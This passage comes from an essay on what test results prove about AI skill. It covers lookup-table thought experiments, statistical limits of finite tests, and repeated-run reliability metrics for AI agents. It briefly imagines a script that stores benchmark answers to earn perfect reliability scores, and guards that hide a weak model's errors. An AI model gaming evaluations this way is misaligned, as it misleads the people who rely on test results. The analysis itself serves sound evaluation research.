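It is also hard to say which variations count as nearby. In Vandenburgh's example, a patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to one side during an X-ray, yet this may change the image's pixels a great deal. The possibility that a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's is remote, even though the two images would be identical. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if it is probable enough in the place where people use the system, which an examiner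 could estimate. But a one-in-a-million lottery win would fall below any practical threshold, so this definition would not support Pritchard's verdict on the lottery. Safety would then be close to reliability under local conditions, and premise 3 would matter less.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Vandenburgh gives his own argument that reliability is not enough. He says that to trust an algorithm is to treat its output as sufficient for belief, so that we stop inquiring and act on it. Many philosophers think only knowledge entitles us to do that. An algorithm is therefore trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires being right for the right reason.

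Vandenburgh illustrates the point with a well-known imaginary court case. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but a court should not hold it liable on that basis alone, because the figure has no connection to this particular crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that declares them all healthy is right 98% of the time without using any information about them. His main example is a Covid detector that relied partly on the empty space above patients' shoulders in chest X-rays.

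He proposes testing whether a model is right for the wrong reasons by constructing cases in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a model correctly identifies a gull on water, the examiner replaces the gull with a warbler and keeps the water. If the model still answers "gull", its original answer was unsafe. The model might still be very accurate in ordinary use, because gulls are usually near water and warblers usually aren't.

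Vandenburgh allows irrelevant features to play a part in the calculation. Suppose that x and y are each 0 or 1, and a program has to report x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1. The program uses y, but y never changes the answer, so the answers are safe.

His argument has a gap because he starts by asking for right reasons but ends up testing for safety. The demon calculator shows that a system can pass every such test for reasons unrelated to its own circuit. Constructed cases can expose a particular wrong reason without establishing that the remaining reasons are good.

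*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) looks for wrong reasons in language models' explanations of their own actions. It argues that when a model acts correctly but explains the action incorrectly, its success is accurate but not apt in Sosa's sense, meaning that the success doesn't come from skill. But an incorrect explanation isn't enough to show a lack of skill, since many skilled cyclists would give a wrong explanation of how they stay upright.

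### The case for trusting a good record

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in response to what Paul Humphreys had called epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to justifying its result. Nobody can check a large computation line by line, as a mathematician can check a proof. If trust required such checking, we would have to stop trusting much of modern science. They hold instead that a belief based on a computation is justified if the computation is reliable.

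There are good reasons to think reliability is enough for trust. People rely on their eyesight without knowing how it works, and nobody thinks they should stop. Explanations of opaque systems can also be wrong, as Vandenburgh admits, whereas outsiders can check a record of successes and failures.

Computational reliabilism bases judgments of reliability on more than an accuracy figure. According to Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, it names four sources of evidence: verification and validation methods, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, applies this to a neural network that was supposed to recognise criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. He thinks this figure doesn't justify calling the network reliable,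 because it came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test data, and no theory of criminality supported it. So a computational reliabilist can also object to right answers reached for bad reasons, but doing so raises some of the questions about how the system works that the theory was meant to avoid.

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) object that counting errors leaves out what the errors are like. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgments and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A simple reliabilist would say the AI's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply with Humphreys' example of Roger, who almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. An error like that makes us doubt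 that his other beliefs about cubes are justified. We understand doctors' mistakes and allow for them, but an AI's mistakes may be bizarre and triggered by details that no human would notice.

This objection understates the AI's advantage. Suppose the AI and the doctor judged the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI made 10 errors while the doctor made 50. If they never erred on the same patient, they disagreed 60 times, and the AI was right in 50 of those cases, or five out of six. If some of their errors coincided, the AI was right in an even larger share of the disagreements. This is true however strange the AI's errors were. A hospital might still prefer the doctor if the AI's ten errors were deadly and the doctor's fifty were minor, but that is a matter of operational safety. Roger's hippopotamus is better evidence about skill, because it suggests that he wasn't going by the shape.

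Humphreys himself went further and concluded that a single outrageous error can oblige us to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán replies that this depends on the cause of the error, which he would investigate by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it was a random fault, he calls it "epistemic bad luck", and we can still call the algorithm reliable.

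For systematic errors, Durán asks what was wrong with the evidence of reliability. The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. For example, evidence that a face recognition system is reliable may not apply to people wearing masks. Then we should suspend judgment until the masks come off or someone updates the system. The evidence may also have been of the wrong kind, as with the criminal faces, and then we need better evidence. Or the evidence may have been incomplete. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán relies on doctors and researchers to find such gaps through debate and cross-checking. He admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case.

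The rerun test is less useful for generative AI, which often gives different answers to the same question. If a chatbot makes a serious error on some question in one run out of 20, a single rerun will miss it 19 times out of 20, even though the fault is permanent. Durán thinks a random error can leave an algorithm's reliability intact, whereas for Pritchard, an error that could affect any answer at random makes the correct answers unsafe.

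### Including the user

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism, but they think it should evaluate how the user forms a belief, because it is a theory of justified belief. Suppose a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. Its map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could be misled in a contaminated laboratory.

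Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays may rely on that memory if being wrong means a small fine, but should check the hours if being wrong would be disastrous. Most users can't assess an AI system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers who are familiar with its main design choices and known problems.

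Users also differ in what they ask. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from software engineering the idea of an operational profile, which states how probable each kind of request x is for a given user. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is

Σ P(x) · F(x),

where P(x) is the probability of the request and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a customer service chatbot handles every refund correctly but fails on every billing dispute. A customer who asks about billing 1% of the time sees a 1% failure rate, and one who asks about it 40% of the time sees 40%.

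Zhao warns against judging reliability by the number of known faults, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a study of large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A benchmark of difficult questions may likewise reveal many weaknesses without showing how often a particular user would run into them.

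Pritchard's practical advice is similar to Schmidt and Blatt's. He says that a user who looks for errors and checks the answers can form safe beliefs. But as with Aristotle's speaker and supervisor, the more the assessment includes the user, the less we learn about the system's own ability.

### When a model has a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In their sense, a model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't mean that the model has intentions. The model can add if there are some background conditions, such as a suitably written prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

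To find out whether a model is trying, evaluators combine a changed-answer test with a same-answer test. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model returns 57, which is correct. In the changed-answer test, the user changes 23 to 24. If the model still returns 57, it wasn't adding. A model that was adding would return 58. In the same-answer test, the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", and a model that was adding would return 57 again.

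The table machine passes both tests within its range. It returns 1,692 for 47 × 36, the same for 36 × 47, and 1,739 for 47 × 37. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case in which Kevin has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised the right answer for every vase, they think it is fair to say he can detect forgeries. If he has memorised only some, but an auctioneer never shows him any others, he has the ability in that job but not in general. By this reasoning, the table machine can multiply two-digit numbers but lacks a general ability to multiply.

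That seems right, but Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure doesn't guarantee it. The procedure discards outputs that don't count as attempts, so that a refusal, for example, isn't mistaken for an inability. The table machine returns nothing for both 123 × 45 and 124 × 45. Because its output doesn't change with the question, the examiner has to discard these blanks as non-attempts. With factors up to 999, the examiner would discard about 99% of the trials and find that the remaining answers are all correct. Harding and Sharadin do warn against ascribing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. This warning, not the definition, prevents the table machine from getting credit for multiplication in general.

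Harding and Sharadin treat the software around a model as part of the background conditions. On their account, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, though it can't exercise that ability in use. This is plausible for a filter that blocks outputs. But when a guard corrects outputs, their definition has the same problem that Greco's definition of ability had with the demon, because it doesn't exclude the guard from the background conditions.

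### When conditions will differ from the tests

Kevin's employer has no reason to care how he recognises forgeries as long as he keeps seeing the same vases. Similarly, a good record in a tested range may be enough for a user whose questions will stay within that range, whether or not the system is skilled. Skill matters most when conditions will change, because stored answers don't extend to new cases and shortcuts may stop working, while a real ability might carry over.

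Even a small change in surroundings can affect whether a system should be trusted. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid but works well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses become unsafe, including the correct ones, though the detector itself hasn't changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that AI models had passed medical tests but real-world use had revealed limitations. Those models are now old, but passing a test still doesn't show how a model will perform when the patients or questions are different.

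Durán describes the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and converted the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. According to Durán, the system had worked on every Ariane 4 flight and in all the tests for Ariane 5. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and the number grew too large. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Any number of further Ariane 4 flights would have improved the software's record without revealing the fault.

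## What a finite set of test questions can prove

Even a test that allowed any question would not avoid the problem with the Ariane 4 flights. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass such a test by looking up every reply.

He had in mind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose it lasts an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team with plenty of money could in principle list all those in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team could write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine then works as follows:

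1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could have typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system processes information.

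Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, even though people designed it. He calls the list machine unintelligent because all it does is search a list. He would say the same even if nobody had written the replies and the list existed by cosmic accident.

Unlike the table machine for multiplication, Block's machine covers everything that fits into the hour, so no question within the test will expose it.

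### Why nobody could build the table

Block estimated that his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is fair, but an examiner is judging a real device and can ignore explanations that couldn't be true of any real device.

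Even much shorter conversations would need a table too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) considers conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ of these, and storing a reply to each would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Conversation is hard to analyse, so Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaced it with addition. Someone who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty 10-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the totals. Levesque compares two books:

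- Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and after the twentieth number reaches a page with the total on it.
- Book B contains the hundred sums of two single digits, along with instructions for adding up a column one digit at a time, writing down the last digit of the result and carrying the rest to the next column.

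Someone who uses Book A is only looking up totals, but the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A partial version with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could store, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list. Book B is a pamphlet, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

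A large table can still be part of a real ability. Levesque imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers. Someone who uses it to sum a list of such numbers, adding each one to a running total and keeping track of the carries, is adding in an unusual number base. If the task were only to add two 10-digit numbers, a single lookup would give the answer, and Levesque would not say that the person could add. The difference is whether a procedure reuses the stored sums to reach totals that are not in the table.

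The argument from size doesn't work when there are few possible questions. Levesque wrote that a typical home computer would have a hard time storing the sums of all pairs of 6-digit numbers. The sums take up about 2.6 terabytes, which now fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Levesque concludes that any device that passes his test must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He would call that addition, however odd the method, provided the device uses no other source of information. This is convincing for addition, where each list has exactly one right total. He argues that nobody could fake a long, unrestricted conversation either, since conversation is far more complex. But a conversation allows many acceptable replies, which leaves more room for tricks. Block mentions ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such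 as "father" and returning stock replies. He suggests that a fairly small table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people. A table with a separate answer for every question would be too large, but that doesn't rule out a mixture of stored answers and rough rules.

### How long a conversation has to be

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation must be before a pure lookup machine runs out of space. He generously estimates that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the lookup table outgrows the universe once a conversation contains about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits, which he rounds to 670. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the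 universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the table would outgrow it at about 800 words.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

One minute of good conversation doesn't by itself rule out stored replies, because a machine that stored only the replies it gave in that minute would need very little space. The storage becomes impossible only if the machine must also hold replies for the conversations that didn't take place, so the examiner needs a reason to think it would have handled those too. Shieber's reason is that the judge chose the questions at random.

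### Choi's measure of intelligence

Choi turns the difference between storing answers and working them out into a number. The "intelligence density" of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that S can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the number of bits needed to write down its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make the other any shorter to describe. Scratch paper doesn't count towards C(S).

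For a table, C(S) is the number of entries times the bits per entry. Products up to 99 × 99 need 14 bits each, so the table machine's 9,801 entries take about 137,000 bits. For long multiplication, Choi allows 700 bits for the single-digit products and 100 for the rules, however long the numbers are.

An adder circuit is a piece of hardware that adds two binary numbers of a fixed width. It needs about five logic gates for each binary digit. Choi puts a gate at about 4 bits, which makes 20 bits per digit if we ignore the wiring. Counting one output for each pair of inputs, as Choi does, gives these densities:

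| System | log₂ N | C in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of products up to 99 × 99 | 13.3 | 137,000 | 0.0001 |
| Table of products up to 999 × 999 | 19.9 | 20,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Adder circuit, 8 binary digits | 16 | 160 | 0.1 |
| Adder circuit, 64 binary digits | 128 | 1,280 | 0.1 |
| Long multiplication, 2-digit factors | 13.3 | 800 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 100-digit factors | 664 | 800 | 0.83 |

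Choi judges a system by how its density changes as the numbers get longer. A table's density falls towards zero, so it only memorises. The density of long multiplication grows without limit, and Choi says that such a system "knows" its domain. The adder's density stays the same because every extra digit needs extra hardware, so Choi says that an adder circuit computes sums but doesn't know addition.

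A general addition program has a fixed description, so it counts as knowing addition by this standard. The program and a 64-digit adder return the same sum for every pair of numbers the adder can accept, so no test within that range could distinguish them. Choi's measure still puts them in different classes.

### Whether an adder circuit knows addition

This follows from the definition, so no observation could contradict it, though Choi calls it "a novel prediction of the framework". Choi answers the general complaint about redefining intelligence by pointing out that no agreed definition exists and that the density is a real physical quantity. Neither point settles whether the density is what separates knowing how to add from not knowing.

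Choi's verdict has some merit. A 64-digit adder can't take a 65-digit number, so an engineer who wants to add longer numbers has to build another circuit. Complexity theorists also distinguish between one program that handles inputs of every size and a family of circuits with a separate circuit for each size. The distinction matters because a designer could wire unrelated answers into each circuit in the family.

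However, the members of the adder family are closely related, because each repeats the same small unit once per digit, with the carry passing from one unit to the next. Levesque's treatment of Book B seems more sensible here. Strictly, Book B covers only lists of twenty 10-digit numbers, but Levesque says we extend "a courtesy" to the person who has learned it, because the book would be easy to adapt to longer lists. We should extend the same courtesy to an adder circuit but not to Book A.

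The verdict also depends on how we measure the description's length. We could describe the repeating unit once and add "repeat this 64 times" instead of listing every gate. If the unit and the instruction took 100 bits, and the width another 6, the density would be 128/106, or about 1.2. At a width of 1,024 digits it would be about 19, and it would keep growing as the width increased, so the same circuits would count as knowing addition.

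Choi can't just use the shortest possible description, because a short program that prints a multiplication table would count as a short description of the table. It would be better to describe each system as it is built but count identical parts only once. The adder would then pass, and the table would still fail because its entries differ. This fits Choi's explanation that an algorithm differs from a table because it reuses a rule. A program reuses its rule one step after another, and the adder does so through a row of identical units.

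Another problem is that Choi allows the two systems different help. Choi's standard example of a system that knows is a man who can add only single digits but has a scratchpad, and Choi counts neither the scratchpad nor the repetition as part of him. With the same help, an 8-digit adder could add numbers of any length, eight digits at a time. It fails only because Choi considers it without paper. Its failure is therefore an objection to the definition as it stands, though not to the contrast between tables and procedures.

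Even a repaired version of Choi's density would not measure skill, because it ignores whether the outputs are correct. A program that always forgot to carry would score about as well as one that added properly. Choi also counts language models among the systems that know, because a fixed model can produce ever more varied text, but that doesn't show whether a particular model can multiply. And an examiner who sees only answers doesn't know C(S). As a practical test, Choi suggests asking a question so large that no stored answer could cover it and checking whether the system still follows a regular rule.

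### How many fresh questions are enough

Many lookup tables are small enough to build and still cover most of a test. Suppose a system that uses one can answer a share q of the questions an examiner might ask and fails on the rest. It answers a random question correctly with probability q, and all n independently chosen questions correctly with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.9, it passes a 50-question test about 0.5% of the time. With q = 0.99, it passes about 61% of the time, and the test would need 300 questions to reduce this to about 5%.

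The same calculation works for any cause of failure. If a system fails on a share p of questions, the probability that it answers n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which this happens only 5% of the time, we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can claim only that the risk is below about 3%. Similarly, 300 correct answers in a row put a system's failure rate below about 1%, and showing that it is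 below one in a million would take 3 million correct answers in a row.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, a run with no failures would happen at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n, which also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss how to use such earlier information in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, though they describe the 3/n rule as very accurate for large n.

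The rule assumes independent trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains. Tests of AI systems can easily break these assumptions:

- **Independence.** Suppose an examiner writes ten question templates and makes 30 versions of each by changing the names. If a system that fails one version fails all 30, the test amounts to ten questions. A clean run then puts the failure rate below only about 26%.
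- **Constant probability.** If the developer updates the system halfway through, the results describe a mixture of two systems.
- **Random choice from the right range.** The result applies only to the range of questions from which the examiner drew the sample, such as products of two-digit factors.
- **Freshness.** If the system's developers had the questions in advance, a table needs to cover only those, and q is 1 for the test whatever it is elsewhere.

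A test is likely to miss rare faults even when its questions are properly sampled. A multiplication program that fails only when both factors end in 777 gets one in a million random pairs of long numbers wrong, so it would pass a test of 300 such pairs 99.97% of the time.

Shieber adapts the calculation to systems that make occasional mistakes, since people don't always reply sensibly either. Suppose we credit a system with a general ability if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and we pass it if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of k random ones. A system below the one-half mark then passes with probability less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100. For k = 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million, which is still small enough for any practical purpose. His threshold of one half is only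 an example and would be far too low for a medical system.

He compares such a test to an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering random challenges. These proofs convince only the person who sets the challenges. A transcript of a flawless conversation looks the same whether the judge chose the questions at random or kept to topics the program handles well, as in a "cooked demo". Readers of a published test result therefore have to trust the examiner about how the questions were chosen.

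### Why more questions can't reveal hidden help

Block tells the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with black in one game and white in the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he needs no ability at chess. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. The program holds two intelligent conversations without storing any replies.

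Block distinguishes his machine, a lookup table, from a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without any intelligence of its own. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas Block's programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. Their task therefore grows with the number of possible questions, since they have to prepare for all of them, while a live solver only has to answer the ones that come up.

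So a limit on size rules out Block's machine but not a relay. Levesque deals with this problem by setting conditions. The person in his example may use pencil and paper but may not phone a friend or use a calculator. Choi requires C(S) to cover everything that contributes to the output, which would include the grandmasters. Both conditions are reasonable, but an examiner can't tell from the answers whether a system meets them.

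Fresh questions don't help either. With a perfect solver behind it, or a perfect guard like the one that corrects Sam's broken calculator, a system answers every question correctly. In the formula, q is 1, and 1ⁿ is 1 however large n gets. A useful way to see what this means is to ask how much a clean run should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(clean run if skilled) / P(clean run if not skilled).

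Suppose a skilled system would make no mistakes. If the alternative is a lookup table that covers 90% of the questions, 50 correct answers multiply the odds in favour of skill by 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194. If the alternative is a weak system with a perfect guard, any number of correct answers leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true if the alternative is a shortcut that works on every question the examiner might draw.

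A guard that sometimes fails is no easier to detect from the score. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong and a guard corrects 99% of its errors. Users then see an error in 0.2% of answers, and the pair passes a test of 300 questions about 55% of the time. An unguarded model with the same error rate would pass equally often.

An examiner can expose a relay by changing how the test is set up instead of adding questions. If Shieber's two judges held their tests on different days, his program would fail at the first message because it would have nobody to forward it to.

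## Repeated-run tests of AI agents and models

Repeating a test a few times takes little extra work, and it distinguishes a model that always fails the same questions from one that fails different questions each time. It also provides evidence that was missing from Pritchard's argument, because if a model answers a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, it could easily have been wrong the first time.

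Two groups published large repeated-run tests in 2026. Rabanser and colleagues had AI agents repeat long tasks, and researchers at Google repeated short questions that most people find easy.

### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps, and the agent must give a short answer that matches the reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer, and it succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

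Each agent attempted every task five times. The team switched off random word choice in the models that allowed it, but the runs still differed. One reason is that rounding errors in a model's calculations can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. An agent's success may therefore depend on how busy the server is, and a run under a different load is a clear example of what philosophers call a nearby case.

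The team also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with faulty tools and with altered data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
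| | Action types | Runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Runs need similar amounts of money and time |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
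| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. The team reports operational safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

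### Three of the formulas

Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and subtracting that from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

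An earlier version of the paper estimated the variance differently, which gave every task with mixed results an outcome consistency of 0. Its consistency figures therefore can't be compared with the corrected ones. Four readers noticed the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page.

Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1).

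An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio compares overall accuracy, not results on individual tasks, so an agent that solved one half of the tasks under normal conditions and only the other half after a change would score a perfect 1, even though every result had flipped.

For calibration, the examiner sorts the N tasks into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence, c, with its success rate, y:

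P = 1 − Σ (n/N) |y − c|,

where n is the number of tasks in the group. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on half of the tasks and solves 80% of them, then reports 50% on the other half and solves 60%. Both gaps are 0.1, so it scores 0.9. An agent that solves 60% of all tasks and reports 60% confidence every time scores 1, although its confidence gives no hint about which tasks it will fail. The discrimination metric covers that weakness.

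OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its consistency score of 0.84 combines scores of 0.83 for outcomes, 0.88 for action types, 0.82 for action order and 0.84 for resources. Its overall reliability score of 0.89 combines consistency with predictability, at 0.84, and robustness, at 0.97.

### A script with a perfect score

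A fixed script that has stored solutions to 30% of the tasks and always fails the rest would have an outcome consistency of 1.0, because every pₜ is 0 or 1. An agent that solves each task 90% of the time would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, although its expected score with only five runs per task is about 0.71. The script would be more consistent but solve a third as many tasks.

The script could also score 1.0 on robustness. If it identified each task by a detail that the examiner doesn't change, such as a name or a booking number, and ignored everything else, rewording the instructions would have no effect. On GAIA, it could return stored answers without using any tools, so broken tools and changed formats would have no effect either. Its accuracy would be 30% before and after each change, giving a ratio of 0.3/0.3 = 1.

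It would also take the same steps at the same cost every time. If it reported 100% confidence on tasks with a stored solution and 0% on the rest, its Brier score would be perfect and its overall reliability would be 1.0. If it reported 30% confidence on every task, its Brier score would still be 0.79 and its overall reliability 0.93. The best of the 15 real agents averaged 0.87 over the two benchmarks.

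Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of capability, so they would not regard this as a mistake. They call an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. The first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. In *New Paper*, a post about the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. They want developers to report reliability "alongside accuracy, not instead of it".

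This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to use an agent, and a reader who sees 30% accuracy next to the script's perfect reliability won't be misled about how much it can do. But it doesn't distinguish a script that has stored solutions to all the tasks from an ideally skilled agent, since both would have perfect accuracy and perfect reliability.

Real agents can also be consistent because they consistently fail. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes these four agents:

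| Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The least accurate and the most accurate of the 15 agents tie for the highest outcome consistency. The two agents in the middle rows have the same overall reliability, although one solves about three times as many tasks as the other.

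### How much reliability improved

The team's main finding is that about two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and switch between them. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in different orders.

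The two ranges are hard to compare because some parts of the reliability score had little room to rise. The least reliable agent scored 0.92 on robustness, and the most reliable scored 0.94. Their consistency scores were 0.72 and 0.82, and their predictability scores were 0.43 and 0.84. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in their overall scores.

Predictability also depends on accuracy more than the team's description suggests. If an agent always reports full confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so an overconfident agent is rated more "reliable" just for solving more tasks. A review of the earlier version on PREreview, an open review site for research papers, recommended checking whether the twelve metrics were correlated. If part of the gain in predictability is a gain in accuracy, reliability in the team's own sense improved even less than the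 overall score suggests.

The high robustness scores also call for caution. The team made 20% of tool calls fail and concluded that most models handle such faults well. But in their published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive retries. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the software worked as described, the agents saw a fault in only about 2% of their calls, and some of the measured robustness came from the retries.

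Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give several reasons why their pessimism might be mistaken. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress need not be slow in absolute terms. A linear extrapolation of the trend at the time would have had agents reaching perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, and they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

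### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them newer than any in the Princeton study. Its 544 questions are short and need no special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that require the same ability.

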